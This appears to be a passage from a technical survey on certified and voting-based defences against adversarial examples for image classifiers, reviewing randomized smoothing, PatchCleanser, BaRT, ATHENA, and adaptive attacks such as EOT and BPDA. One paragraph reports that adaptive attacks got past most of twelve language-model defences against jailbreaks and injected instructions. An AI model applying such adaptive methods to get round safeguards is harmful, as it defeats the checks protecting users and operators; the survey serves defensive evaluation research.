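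Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust and Accurate* that methods which choose smoothing settings for each input often lose their statistical validity. Their system, ACES, chooses between a smoothed classifier with a guarantee and a more accurate ordinary classifier without one. The choice depends on whether the entropy of the prediction is below a cut-off on most noisy copies. ACES runs CERTIFY twice, once for the choice and once for the label, each with $\alpha/2$, and reports the smaller radius. If the choice is too close to decide, ACES returns a label only if both classifiers agree on it.

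On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier alone was 83.4% accurate and the smoothed one 57.2%. With a low cut-off, ACES reached 80.0% accuracy and certified 28.2% of images as correct at radius 1.0, compared with 42.2% for the smoothed classifier alone. Most of ACES's correct answers therefore had no guarantee at that radius, but an operator can see which ones did.

### Removing the noise before the vote

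An ordinary classifier has rarely seen images with strong noise and does badly on them. Cohen and colleagues solved this by retraining, which an operator using someone else's model can't do. Salman and others introduced denoised smoothing in 2020. It places a denoiser $D$ in front of the classifier and votes over $f(D(x + \varepsilon))$. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it holds for the denoiser and classifier combined.

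In 2022, Carlini and others used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They pick the diffusion step $t^*$ whose noise matches $\sigma$, scale the noisy image to fit, and let the model estimate the clean image in a single pass. DiffPure, by contrast, removes noise step by step, which takes longer and lets errors build up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show what a single pass leaves behind. If $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\tilde\epsilon$ the model's estimate, both in units of $\sigma$, the classifier receives

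$$x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \tilde\epsilon).$$

Any error in the estimate grows in proportion to $\sigma$ and produces images unlike those the classifier trained on. Carlini and others had already fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images to reduce this problem. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on deliberately hard cases, which they create by drawing random noise and adjusting it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising.

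Their comparison on ImageNet gives these certified accuracies.

| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on hard cases | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The best figures are well above the 49% and 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached at radii 0.5 and 1.0 in 2019. Much of the gain probably comes from larger and better networks, since the 2025 system combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a modern classifier. The test used only 100 images, so the measured 74% is compatible with a true value from about 64% to 82%. The lead over the second row at radius 0.5 is six images.

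CIFAR-10 allows a fairer comparison because all the smoothing methods there use the same type of network. An ordinary classifier behind the denoiser reached 61.4% accuracy at radius 0.25 and 23.0% at radius 1.0, while retraining on noise gave 61.0% and 22.0%. The denoiser thus removed the need for retraining but added little accuracy. Fine-tuning on hard cases raised accuracy to 69.6% at radius 0.25 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. SmoothAdv, an older method that uses no denoiser and trains the classifier on attacks against the smoothed vote, did better at radius 0.25, with 74.9%.

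A denoiser can itself be random, so one can also vote over several of its runs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests methods that denoise in several random steps, and finds that going from one vote to five raises certified accuracy but lowers accuracy on clean images. A likely reason, as described earlier, is that voting removes errors on easy images, which raises the radius, but adds errors on hard ones.

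### Ensembles and random weights

More draws reveal $p_A$ more precisely, but they can't raise it. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, raise it by averaging the logits of several networks on each noisy copy. Their networks share one design and training method and differ only in the random seed. If the fluctuations of any two networks have correlation $\zeta$, averaging $k$ of them multiplies the variance of the logit margin by

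$$\frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

which approaches $\zeta$ as $k$ grows. Shared fluctuations therefore limit an ensemble in the same way that shared errors limit a vote.

For a rough example with two classes, suppose the margin of the correct class follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The margin is positive on 84% of noisy copies, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.50. Averaging ten networks with $\zeta = 0.5$ reduces the variance to 55% of its original value. The margin is then positive on 91% of copies, and the radius grows to 0.67. If the mean margin is negative, averaging makes the wrong answer more stable.

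With ensembles of 3 to 10 networks, Horváth and colleagues increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single member on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To reduce computation, they fix the radius in advance and draw noise in stages, stopping early on clear cases, which cut the number of draws by a factor of up to 55. They also run a few members of the ensemble first on each noisy copy, and run the rest only if those few disagree.

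Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add Gaussian noise to the network's weights as well as the input and take the majority vote. They prove an upper limit on the error rate for new inputs from the same source, which still holds when an attacker changes each input within its radius. Cohen and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, covers one input at a time and doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. But Jin and colleagues give one term in their limit only up to a constant factor, so an operator can't calculate a percentage from it.

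In their experiments, the radius for a single input is

$$R = \sqrt{-2\sigma^2 \ln\!\Big(1 - \big(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)} .$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a split of 90% to 10%, this gives 0.51, compared with 0.64 from Cohen and colleagues' formula, though the two votes differ because the weights also vary here. The theory suggests keeping the weight matrices from stretching their inputs strongly. A training penalty on such stretching modestly increased the certified radii and added at most 3.3% to training time. Jin and colleagues caution that their results are not comparable with those for ordinary smoothing.

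### PatchCleanser: agreement across masks

An attacker can also print an adversarial patch, the kind of attack SmoothVLM addresses, and stick it on an object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against this by masking parts of the image. The operator has to assume a maximum patch size and choose a set of masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

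A square patch that takes up 2% of a 224 by 224 image is about 32 by 32 pixels. With six mask positions in each direction, the masks move in steps of 33 pixels and have to be 64 pixels wide. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63 and just fits under the first mask, while one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

PatchCleanser checks for agreement in two rounds because a majority vote over the 36 masked images would not be safe. For most patch positions, only one mask hides the whole patch, so the attacker may win the other 35 votes.

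1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again.
3. If all the labels under one of these first masks agree with its own label, return that label. If this happens for none of them, return the majority label from the first round.

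Suppose a patch makes the model label a picture of a dog as "cat". In the first round, 34 masks give "cat", one gives "dog" because it hides the patch, and one gives "fox" for some other reason. Adding a second mask anywhere to the "dog" mask keeps the patch hidden, so the label should still be "dog", and the system returns it. The "fox" mask leaves the patch visible, but one of the second masks hides it and gives "dog", so the labels differ and the system discards "fox".

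The proof requires the model to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, a condition Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. If this condition holds, the system can't return a wrong label at any of the three points where it can answer.

- All first-round labels agree on a wrong class. This is impossible, because one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- A differing first mask gives a wrong label, and all the second masks agree with it. This is also impossible, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
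- The system falls back on a wrong majority. In that case the correct label was in the minority, and it came from a mask that hides the patch. All its second-round labels would have been correct, so the system would already have returned it.

No patch of the assumed size can affect all 36 copies, just as no injected value could corrupt both copies in the Apache server of 2008. SmoothVLM's guarantee against patches depends on an assumption about how the attack responds to masking, whereas two-mask correctness depends only on how the model behaves on clean images. Anyone with labelled images can check it by trying all 666 single masks and pairs of masks.

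PatchCleanser's certificate is limited because checking it requires labels. CERTIFY can give a radius for an unlabelled input during deployment, but PatchCleanser's operator can't check two-mask correctness on an image that may already contain a patch. The certified accuracy therefore estimates what share of images of a given kind are safe, without identifying which ones. A unanimous first round still provides some evidence about a received image, because at least one of the labels comes from a copy without any attacker pixels.

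On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier and a patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier certified defence. Its accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, compared with 54.6% for that defence and 84.8% for the undefended model. When an image is classified correctly but not certified, some pair of masks changes the label, perhaps usually by hiding the object. An attack on such an image may or may not exist.

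Certified accuracy falls when the attacker has more freedom. It was 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, which covers a quarter of the picture. In a test on 500 images, it fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle with 1% of the pixels instead of only a square. It was 63.2% for one square of 2% but 45.8% for two squares of 1% each, because the masks have to cover every combination of two positions.

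Processing an image with 36 masks took 0.67 seconds. Using fewer masks requires making each one larger, and the fastest setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still describes it as the best certified patch defence for single-label images.

If abstaining is acceptable, the first round alone can give a higher certified accuracy. Minority Reports, an older defence, also masks the image, but it raises an alert when the predictions conflict instead of trying to recover the label. Using the same masks, Xiang and colleagues measured its certified accuracy at up to 74.3%. That figure counts an alert as a success, so on the certified images an attacker can still prevent an answer but can't get a wrong one released.

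## Attackers who optimise against all variants at once

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections were measured against static attackers, who prepare their images against the undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows the transformations and the agreement rule, and looks for one change that fools the model on enough of the altered copies to satisfy the rule. Unlike PatchCleanser, a system that blurs, compresses or posterises the whole image cannot guarantee that any copy is free of the attacker's changes.

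### One perturbation, several conditions

Suppose the attacker wants the system to release a particular wrong label $t$. With one model and $K$ variants, that takes a perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(T_k(x + \delta)) = t \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K .$$

If such a $\delta$ exists, every run returns $t$, so an adjudicator that compares labels accepts it. If the adjudicator compares probabilities, the attacker also needs $s(x + \delta) \le \tau$. Each extra variant adds a condition that $\delta$ must meet, which can only shrink the set of perturbations that work or leave it unchanged. The set becomes empty only if the conditions conflict. They always conflict in the N-variant Apache server, but they need not when the variants are a blurred photograph and a compressed one.

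A rough geometric model shows what the extra conditions cost. Treat each variant's class boundary as flat, and suppose that fooling any one variant takes a perturbation of length $d$ in that variant's most vulnerable direction. If any two of these directions have cosine similarity $c$, the shortest perturbation that fools all $K$ variants has length

$$d \, \sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,c}} .$$

With three variants and directions at right angles ($c = 0$), this is $1.73\,d$. With $c = 0.5$, it is $1.22\,d$ for three variants and $1.38\,d$ for 22, and it never exceeds $1.41\,d$ however many variants are used. The attack becomes impossible only if the directions point away from one another, which for three variants means $c = -0.5$. A transformation has to leave the picture recognisable to the same model, so the directions are probably fairly similar.

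Real class boundaries are curved, so attackers search step by step. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, write the search as one minimisation,

$$\min_\delta \; L\big(f(x+\delta), t\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)), t\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $L$ measures how far an output lies from the wrong label $t$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the change counts. To fool several networks as well, the attacker adds the same terms for each of them.

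They tested this on ImageNet with three networks. Each network compared its output on the original image with its output on one transformed copy, and the system raised an alarm if two of the three found a large difference. The detector caught static attacks well. They then optimised adversarial images against three transformations (shifting, blurring and Gaussian noise), changing each pixel by up to about 13 brightness steps. Each image took 250 seconds to prepare on a four-GPU workstation. Against these images, some transformations did worse than chance. Noise did better than most, but its AUROC still fell to about 0.82. Transformations that the attack had not been optimised against also became much less effective, especially at mild settings, so an operator who keeps one transformation secret can't count on it to catch what the published ones miss.

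Nesti and colleagues propose a countermeasure that relies on a secret mask. The operator adds this fixed pattern of small pixel changes to every incoming image. The mask is optimised so that attacks built to survive blur and shifts become sensitive to them again. Nesti and colleagues also built a second mask from different images, as an attacker might, and attacks prepared for that mask did not get past the real one. But the mask is just another transformation, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew it could optimise against it along with the others.

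### Feature squeezing against an attacker who knows it

Warren He and four co-authors made the best-known test of this kind in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. An early version of the feature-squeezing detector compared every pair among the original image, a reduced-colour copy and a median-filtered copy. Against static attacks, it had been right 99.74% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images.

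The adaptive attack searched for a perturbation that misled the model on both the original and the smoothed copy. Rounding colours gives the search no gradient to follow, so the attack left the reduced-colour copy out of the gradient calculation and only checked it during the search. The attack succeeded on every image tested. These were a random sample of 100 per dataset, excluding those the model already got wrong. The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

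| System | Dataset | Size without the defence | Size with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit colour alone | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| 3×3 median alone | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Detector with 1-bit colour and 2×2 median | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| 3-bit colour alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| Detector with 3-bit colour and 2×2 median | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |

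The median filter gave no protection, although it had been the best single squeezer against static attacks on CIFAR-10. In the last three rows, the attack beat the combined detector with smaller perturbations than it needed against colour reduction alone. But an image that fools the combined detector will nearly always fool the colour reduction inside it, so the search against colour reduction alone must have missed smaller perturbations. All these sizes are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

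On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for ordinary images, so the model's outputs were more consistent on the attacked images. Lowering the threshold would have flagged ordinary images first.

Xu and colleagues replied that attackers can adapt to squeezing, but that it makes their task harder. In the table, the combined detector roughly tripled the size of the perturbation on both datasets, which supports the reply, though much more for MNIST's handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10's photographs. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 4.76, if spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 43 brightness steps, which is clearly visible against a black background. The attack also aimed for a threshold of 0.3076, whereas the later MNIST detector has a threshold of 0.0029 and would have flagged most of the attacked images, whose scores averaged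 0.209. Beating that threshold might take even larger changes. On CIFAR-10, however, a perturbation of length 0.601, spread evenly, changes each value by less than 3 brightness steps, and the attack's scores were already far below the later threshold of 1.14.

He and his co-authors found the same pattern in two other combinations. One used a general classifier and up to 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, and treated their agreement as a sign of a genuine image. For every image, the attack made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on a randomly chosen wrong label, with perturbations 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier. The other combined three separately published attack detectors and raised an alarm if any of them fired. On CIFAR-10, this raised the perturbation size needed for an attack from 0.11 to 0.18.

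They suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, and tested this by preparing attacks against one detector at a time. These attacks also fooled another detector in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. In the geometric model, this corresponds to overlapping vulnerable directions, so much of the perturbation needed to fool one detector also helps to fool the other two.

### Random draws and rounding

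A gradient-based attack on a system of variants can face two obstacles. Random transformations change the gradient with every draw, and rounding makes it zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. In 2018, Athalye and others published standard methods for overcoming both.

For randomness, the evaluator averages the gradient over many draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ of the transformation's settings,

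$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x \, J\big(f(T_{\theta_i}(x)), y\big),$$

and follows the average. This is expectation over transformation (EOT). It finds changes that work on most draws, including draws that the attacker has never seen. For rounding, the evaluator runs the real transformation forwards to get the model's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. The usual name is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The crudest substitute treats the transformation as if it had left the image unchanged, which is reasonable for mild rounding because no pixel moves far.

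Both methods matter because a failed attack may mean either that no small perturbation fools the system or that the search followed a useless gradient and missed one. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* recounts how Athalye and others got past most defences of the time by dealing with such misleading gradients. In 2020 Tramèr and others defeated thirteen more. Most of these had come with adaptive tests, but the tests had reused attacks designed for earlier defences. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore only an upper limit, as are the perturbation sizes in the last table.

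### Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) made the boldest claim for random variants. Its system, BaRT, alters each copy of the input with several transformations drawn at random from a large pool that includes JPEG compression, noise, swirls, zooms and colour shifts. The strength and order of the transformations are also random. The model runs on several of these copies, and the system combines the predictions. The paper reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues, who re-evaluated BaRT three years later, describe the reported ImageNet result as an increase from 1.5% to 36%.

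Raff and colleagues deliberately chose transformations already known to fail alone, and tested the combination against adaptive attacks using both EOT and BPDA. In the supplement, they argue that no single perturbation can satisfy so many random combinations. As evidence, they report that the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps of the attack averaged 0.28 without transformations, 0.066 with five and 0.016 with ten. They interpret this as a sign that the attack has no consistent direction, though they say it does not prove that BaRT will always withstand attack.

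Noisy estimates of a perfectly consistent gradient direction could also have a cosine similarity as low as 0.016 with each other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.002, roughly an eighth of 0.016. Suppose each gradient estimate is a fixed true direction plus noise that shrinks as the number of draws grows. Raff and colleagues averaged 40 draws per step. In this simple model, averaging 4,000 draws would raise the similarity from 0.016 to about 0.62. An attacker can get much of this benefit without extra draws by carrying the average over from one step to the next.

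Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They first changed only how the attack computed its gradients. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps.

| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy, nearly all BaRT transformations | Accuracy, differentiable ones only |
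|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Networks trained to imitate them, as in BaRT's own test | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Transformations ignored | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The approximation that Raff and colleagues had relied on was worse than no approximation. One reason is that, in the small networks that imitate the transformations, an output pixel can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks can't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. Much of BaRT's apparent strength had thus come from a poor approximation of the transformations.

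Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this type. They chose only differentiable transformations, so that exact gradients were available, and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. The resulting defence looked excellent against the usual EOT attack.

| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
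| Usual EOT attack | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack, a standard test suite, with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Their own attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

Their attack works mainly by reducing the noise in the gradient. It averages the logits over the draws before computing the loss, similar to how the defence averages softmax probabilities, and it carries momentum over from earlier steps. It still needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off. AutoAttack did badly partly because it tends to stop as soon as an image fools the model once, and a single success against a random system may be luck.

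On Imagenette, the same defence is 70.8% or 6.3% robust, depending on the attack. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where nearly 30% of images withstood even the strongest attack. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that the transformations made the model more robust on CIFAR-10, though by less than adversarial training did for a single model.

These experiments averaged predictions and never abstained, so they don't directly test an adjudicator that looks for disagreement. An attack that changes the averaged prediction may still leave a few runs with the right label, and a strict adjudicator would detect the disagreement. Randomness can also help attackers who are able to retry. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each attack by its average success rate, but mention that it might be more realistic to count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. An image that gets through 20%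 of the time has a 67% chance of getting through at least once in five submissions. However, the failed attempts may raise flags in a system that abstains, an advantage that a plain vote lacks.

Liu, DiValentin and colleagues tested BaRT's idea as a disagreement detector in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*. They applied chains of transformations drawn from a collection of 33 and compared the model's predictions on the transformed and original inputs. Against a repeated-gradient attack on an ImageNet model, 9% of the combinations detected nothing and 32% detected less than half of the attacks. These weak combinations included some with five or more transformations. Liu and colleagues recommend three strong smoothing filters instead, but chose them using results against the fast gradient sign method and a Carlini and Wagner attack. Neither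 attack was designed to survive smoothing, so these results are little evidence of how the filters would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### Larger ensembles

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue that small sets of weak defences fail because they are small. Their system uses 22 transformations on CIFAR-100, a photo collection with 100 classes, and 72 on MNIST. It trains a separate model for each transformation, rather than running one model on several copies. Against static attacks, it usually made fewer errors than an adversarially trained model.

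The adaptive test on CIFAR-100 targeted a majority vote of all 22 models. The greedy attack picks one model that still gives the right answer, adds a perturbation aimed at fooling it, checks which other models are now wrong too, and repeats. When the perturbation was limited to at most 5% of the image's length as a vector, 7.4% of attacked images fooled the vote. With a limit of 27.5%, the share rose to 71.8%, and an average of 18 of the 22 models were wrong. Each of these images took 34 seconds to make, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model.

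Meng and colleagues count the attack's computation time and distortion in the defence's favour. The distortion was heavy, with perturbations averaging 22% of the image's length, or about 30 brightness steps per value on a typical photograph. But 34 seconds is a short wait for anyone with a reason to attack. The greedy method also never optimises against all the models jointly, because each addition to the perturbation targets a single model and uses the one-step gradient sign method. Optimising against all 22 models at once might well find much smaller perturbations. Meng and colleagues did run a joint attack against averaged logits, and it grew more successful as they gave it access to more of the models, without larger perturbations. They stress that its computation time grew as well.

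On average, 18 of the 22 models agreed, which was enough to win a vote but not to reach a consensus. A rule that required unanimity would therefore have flagged many of the images that won the vote. However, the attack only needed a majority, and it might have fooled more models if it had needed all 22. Requiring unanimity would also have withheld many correct answers, because 22 models rarely agree on every ordinary image when there are 100 classes.

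The cycle repeated in 2024 with *Ensemble everything everywhere*, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave one network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers, using a rule that limits the influence of any single prediction. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps and no adversarial training. Attacks on the system also produced visible features of the target class, which suggested that it had learned something closer to human perception. Within months, Jie Zhang and others found that the randomness and the combining rule had hidden the gradient. They used standard adaptive methods to bring accuracy below 15% on both datasets at the same limit, which showed that the visible features were not a reliable sign of robustness.

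Language-model safeguards have fared similarly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and others tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and injected instructions. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. MELON, one of the twelve, was also vulnerable, although it compares two runs of an agent, the second with the user's request masked. The test did not include JailGuard or VALD. The published results for VALD and RESTA come from attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence, so given the results above, their detection rates should count as upper limits.

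### When the model stops reacting to the transformation

Gao, Shumailov and others offer a general reason for these failures in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). A random transformation disrupts the attack but also lowers the model's accuracy, so operators usually train the model on transformed images to recover it. This training makes the model more invariant, meaning that the transformation changes its output less. It also weakens the defence, because the transformation protected the model only by changing its output on attacked images.

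In the extreme case, the model is completely invariant, so that $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every image, including attacked ones. Any perturbation that fools the undefended model then fools it on every variant too. The disagreement score is always zero, so the operator gets no false flags and no detections. In less extreme cases, greater accuracy on ordinary variants still tends to reduce protection. Gao and others showed this trade-off in theory and in experiments. They also found that many random defences contain too little randomness to stop even an ordinary gradient attack that doesn't average over draws at each step. Such an attack still does some averaging because it takes many steps, each with a fresh draw.

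An operator wants a model whose answers stay the same when ordinary images are transformed but change when attacked images are. Bahat and colleagues found that training on flipped images did not ruin the flip test, so a model can, to some degree, be invariant on ordinary images without being invariant on attacked ones. But their result concerns an attacker who did not know about the flip, whereas an adaptive attacker searches specifically for attacked images on which the model's answers stay the same.

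### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that letting a system abstain gives the defender only a limited advantage, even though the system then only has to detect an attack, not classify the altered image correctly. Suppose a system answers correctly on an ordinary image $x$ and either abstains or answers correctly on every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that always answers and withstands attacks up to distance $\epsilon/2$.

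1. Take the received image $x'$, which may be an attacked version of $x$.
2. Search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the system doesn't flag.
3. Return the system's label for that image.

The search always finds an image, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the system answers on it. Any image it finds lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its label is correct.

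An operator can use this to check a claim. Suppose a consensus system is claimed to flag 5% of ordinary images, mislabel another 5%, and release a wrong answer on a further 10% when an attacker changes them by up to 8 brightness steps. The remaining 80% would meet Tramèr's condition, so there would exist a classifier that is at least 80% accurate under any change of up to 4 steps. If researchers have tried for years and not come close to such a classifier, the claim is doubtful. Tramèr applied this test to more than a dozen published detectors, and most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

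The argument ignores running time. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of up to 4 steps in either direction allows 9 options for each of 3,072 values, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to search, so nobody can run the resulting classifier. A fast and robust detector might exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. The proof casts doubt on extraordinary detection results but does not rule them out.

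The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$, an operator can guard against wrong answers from attacks up to $\epsilon$ by releasing an answer only if the label is the same everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of the received image. If the attacker moved the original image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to produce $x'$, the point halfway between them lies within $\epsilon/2$ of both. Its label is correct because the classifier is robust around $x$, and it matches the released answer because the label is constant around $x'$. Checking that the label is constant normally requires the same impossible search, but randomized smoothing can instead certify a radius within which the label doesn't change. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images as correct at radius 0.5. If an operator releases only answers with a certified radius of at least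 0.5, no $L_2$ attack up to length 1.0 can produce a wrong answer on those 49%, apart from the small chance of error each certificate allows. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the right answer at that length, without abstaining, for only 37%.

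## Majority decisions compared with a single run and with a hardened model

Researchers measure the benefit of a vote against three different baselines, and the same vote can look good against one and poor against another.

- Comparing a vote with one run of the same defended model shows what the extra runs add.
- Comparing it with the undefended model shows what the transformation and the extra runs add together. A large gain may come entirely from the transformation.
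- Comparing it with an adversarially trained model shows whether an operator who can retrain the model should do that instead.

Most of the evidence concerns diffusion purification, in which a diffusion model adds noise to an image and redraws it. The noise is different each time, so an operator can purify one image repeatedly and take a majority vote over the classifier's answers for the resulting copies. *DensePure* (2022) was an early example. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, with an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps.

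### Why a vote steadies wrong answers too

Take one attacked image, and let $\theta$ be the probability that a single run labels it correctly. With fresh noise, the runs on that image are independent, so a majority of $n$ runs (for odd $n$) is right with probability

$$M_n(\theta) = \sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j}\, \theta^j (1-\theta)^{n-j} .$$

If $\theta$, the chance that a single run is right, is 0.6 for an image, a majority of 5 runs is right 68% of the time and a majority of 51 runs about 93% of the time. If $\theta$ is 0.4, these figures fall to 32% and 7%. Voting makes the model's usual result on an image more likely, whether that result is right or wrong. With very many runs, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of images with $\theta$ above one half.

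Voting raises average accuracy if the gains on images with $\theta$ above one half outweigh the losses on those below, counting only images where the runs disagree. Suppose 30 of 100 attacked images have $\theta = 0.6$ and the model always gets the other 70 wrong. A single run is right on 18% of the images and a majority vote of 51 runs on about 28%, even though $\theta$ is below one half for most images. Now suppose the model always gets 60 images right and the other 40 have $\theta = 0.4$. A single run is then right on 76% of the images and the vote on only 63%.

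Amplification also changes the attacker's task. An attack that lowers $\theta$ from 0.6 to 0.4 on an image reduces accuracy on that image by 20 percentage points for a single run, but by about 85 points for a vote of 51. If $\theta$ is still 0.6 after the attack, the attacker gains very little against the vote.

### One purification or fifty

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) compared one run with many in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images, taking 100 steps per image and averaging over 20 random purifications at each step. They then purified each saved attacked image again, either once or 50 times.

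The MEFA attack computes the exact gradient through the whole purifier. This normally takes too much memory, because a diffusion purifier may apply its network 100 times and the computer has to store the network's internal values for every application. MEFA stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the other values one step at a time as it works backward through the purifier. This keeps memory use constant but roughly doubles the running time.

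The result of the 50 runs seems to be an average of the classifier's logits, not a count of labels. The attack optimises against the same average, estimated from 20 draws, so it is already adapted to the vote. Counting labels might give somewhat different figures, since a few very confident errors can dominate an average.

Du and colleagues tested two diffusion purifiers and an energy-based one, which uses a network to score how typical an image looks and makes the image more typical in 1,500 small, noisy steps. The $L_2$ attacks had a limit of 0.5.

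| Purifier and attack | Ordinary images, 1 run | Ordinary images, 50 runs | Attacked images, 1 run | Attacked images, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure), $L_\infty$ | 88.82% | 93.33% | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure), $L_2$ | 90.79% | 94.62% | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| Discrete diffusion, $L_\infty$ | 82.55% | 90.79% | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| Discrete diffusion, $L_2$ | 82.74% | 89.81% | 64.71% | 68.23% |
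| Energy-based, $L_\infty$ | 75.88% | 84.51% | 8.43% | 6.08% |
| Energy-based, $L_2$ | 75.88% | 84.51% | 41.96% | 41.76% |

On ordinary images, taking the majority of 50 runs raised accuracy by 3.8 to 8.6 points. On attacked images, it raised accuracy only in the two rows where a single run was right more than half the time. Amplification makes this pattern likely but not certain, because the average doesn't show how $\theta$ varies between images. Under a weaker attack on the energy-based purifier, for example, accuracy rose from 44.14% to 49.80% even though a single run was usually wrong.

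Du and colleagues also repeated the measurement three times on 60 attacked images, using the continuous diffusion purifier.

| Runs per image | Accuracy in the three trials | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 54.44% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00%, 58.33%, 60.00% | 57.78% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 56.67% | 1.67 points |

A researcher who purified each image once could have reported 48% or 58% for the same defence. Three trials are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but the decline agrees with the theory. Voting removes only the variation from the purifier's random draws. With 60 images, the choice of images alone still gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, however many runs each image gets.

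If the noise of single runs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, it is about 1.8 points for 510 images. The fall from 43.53% to 41.76% could therefore be chance. The discrete purifier's fall of 6.1 points and the continuous purifier's rise of 7.7 points under the $L_2$ attack are much harder to explain by chance.

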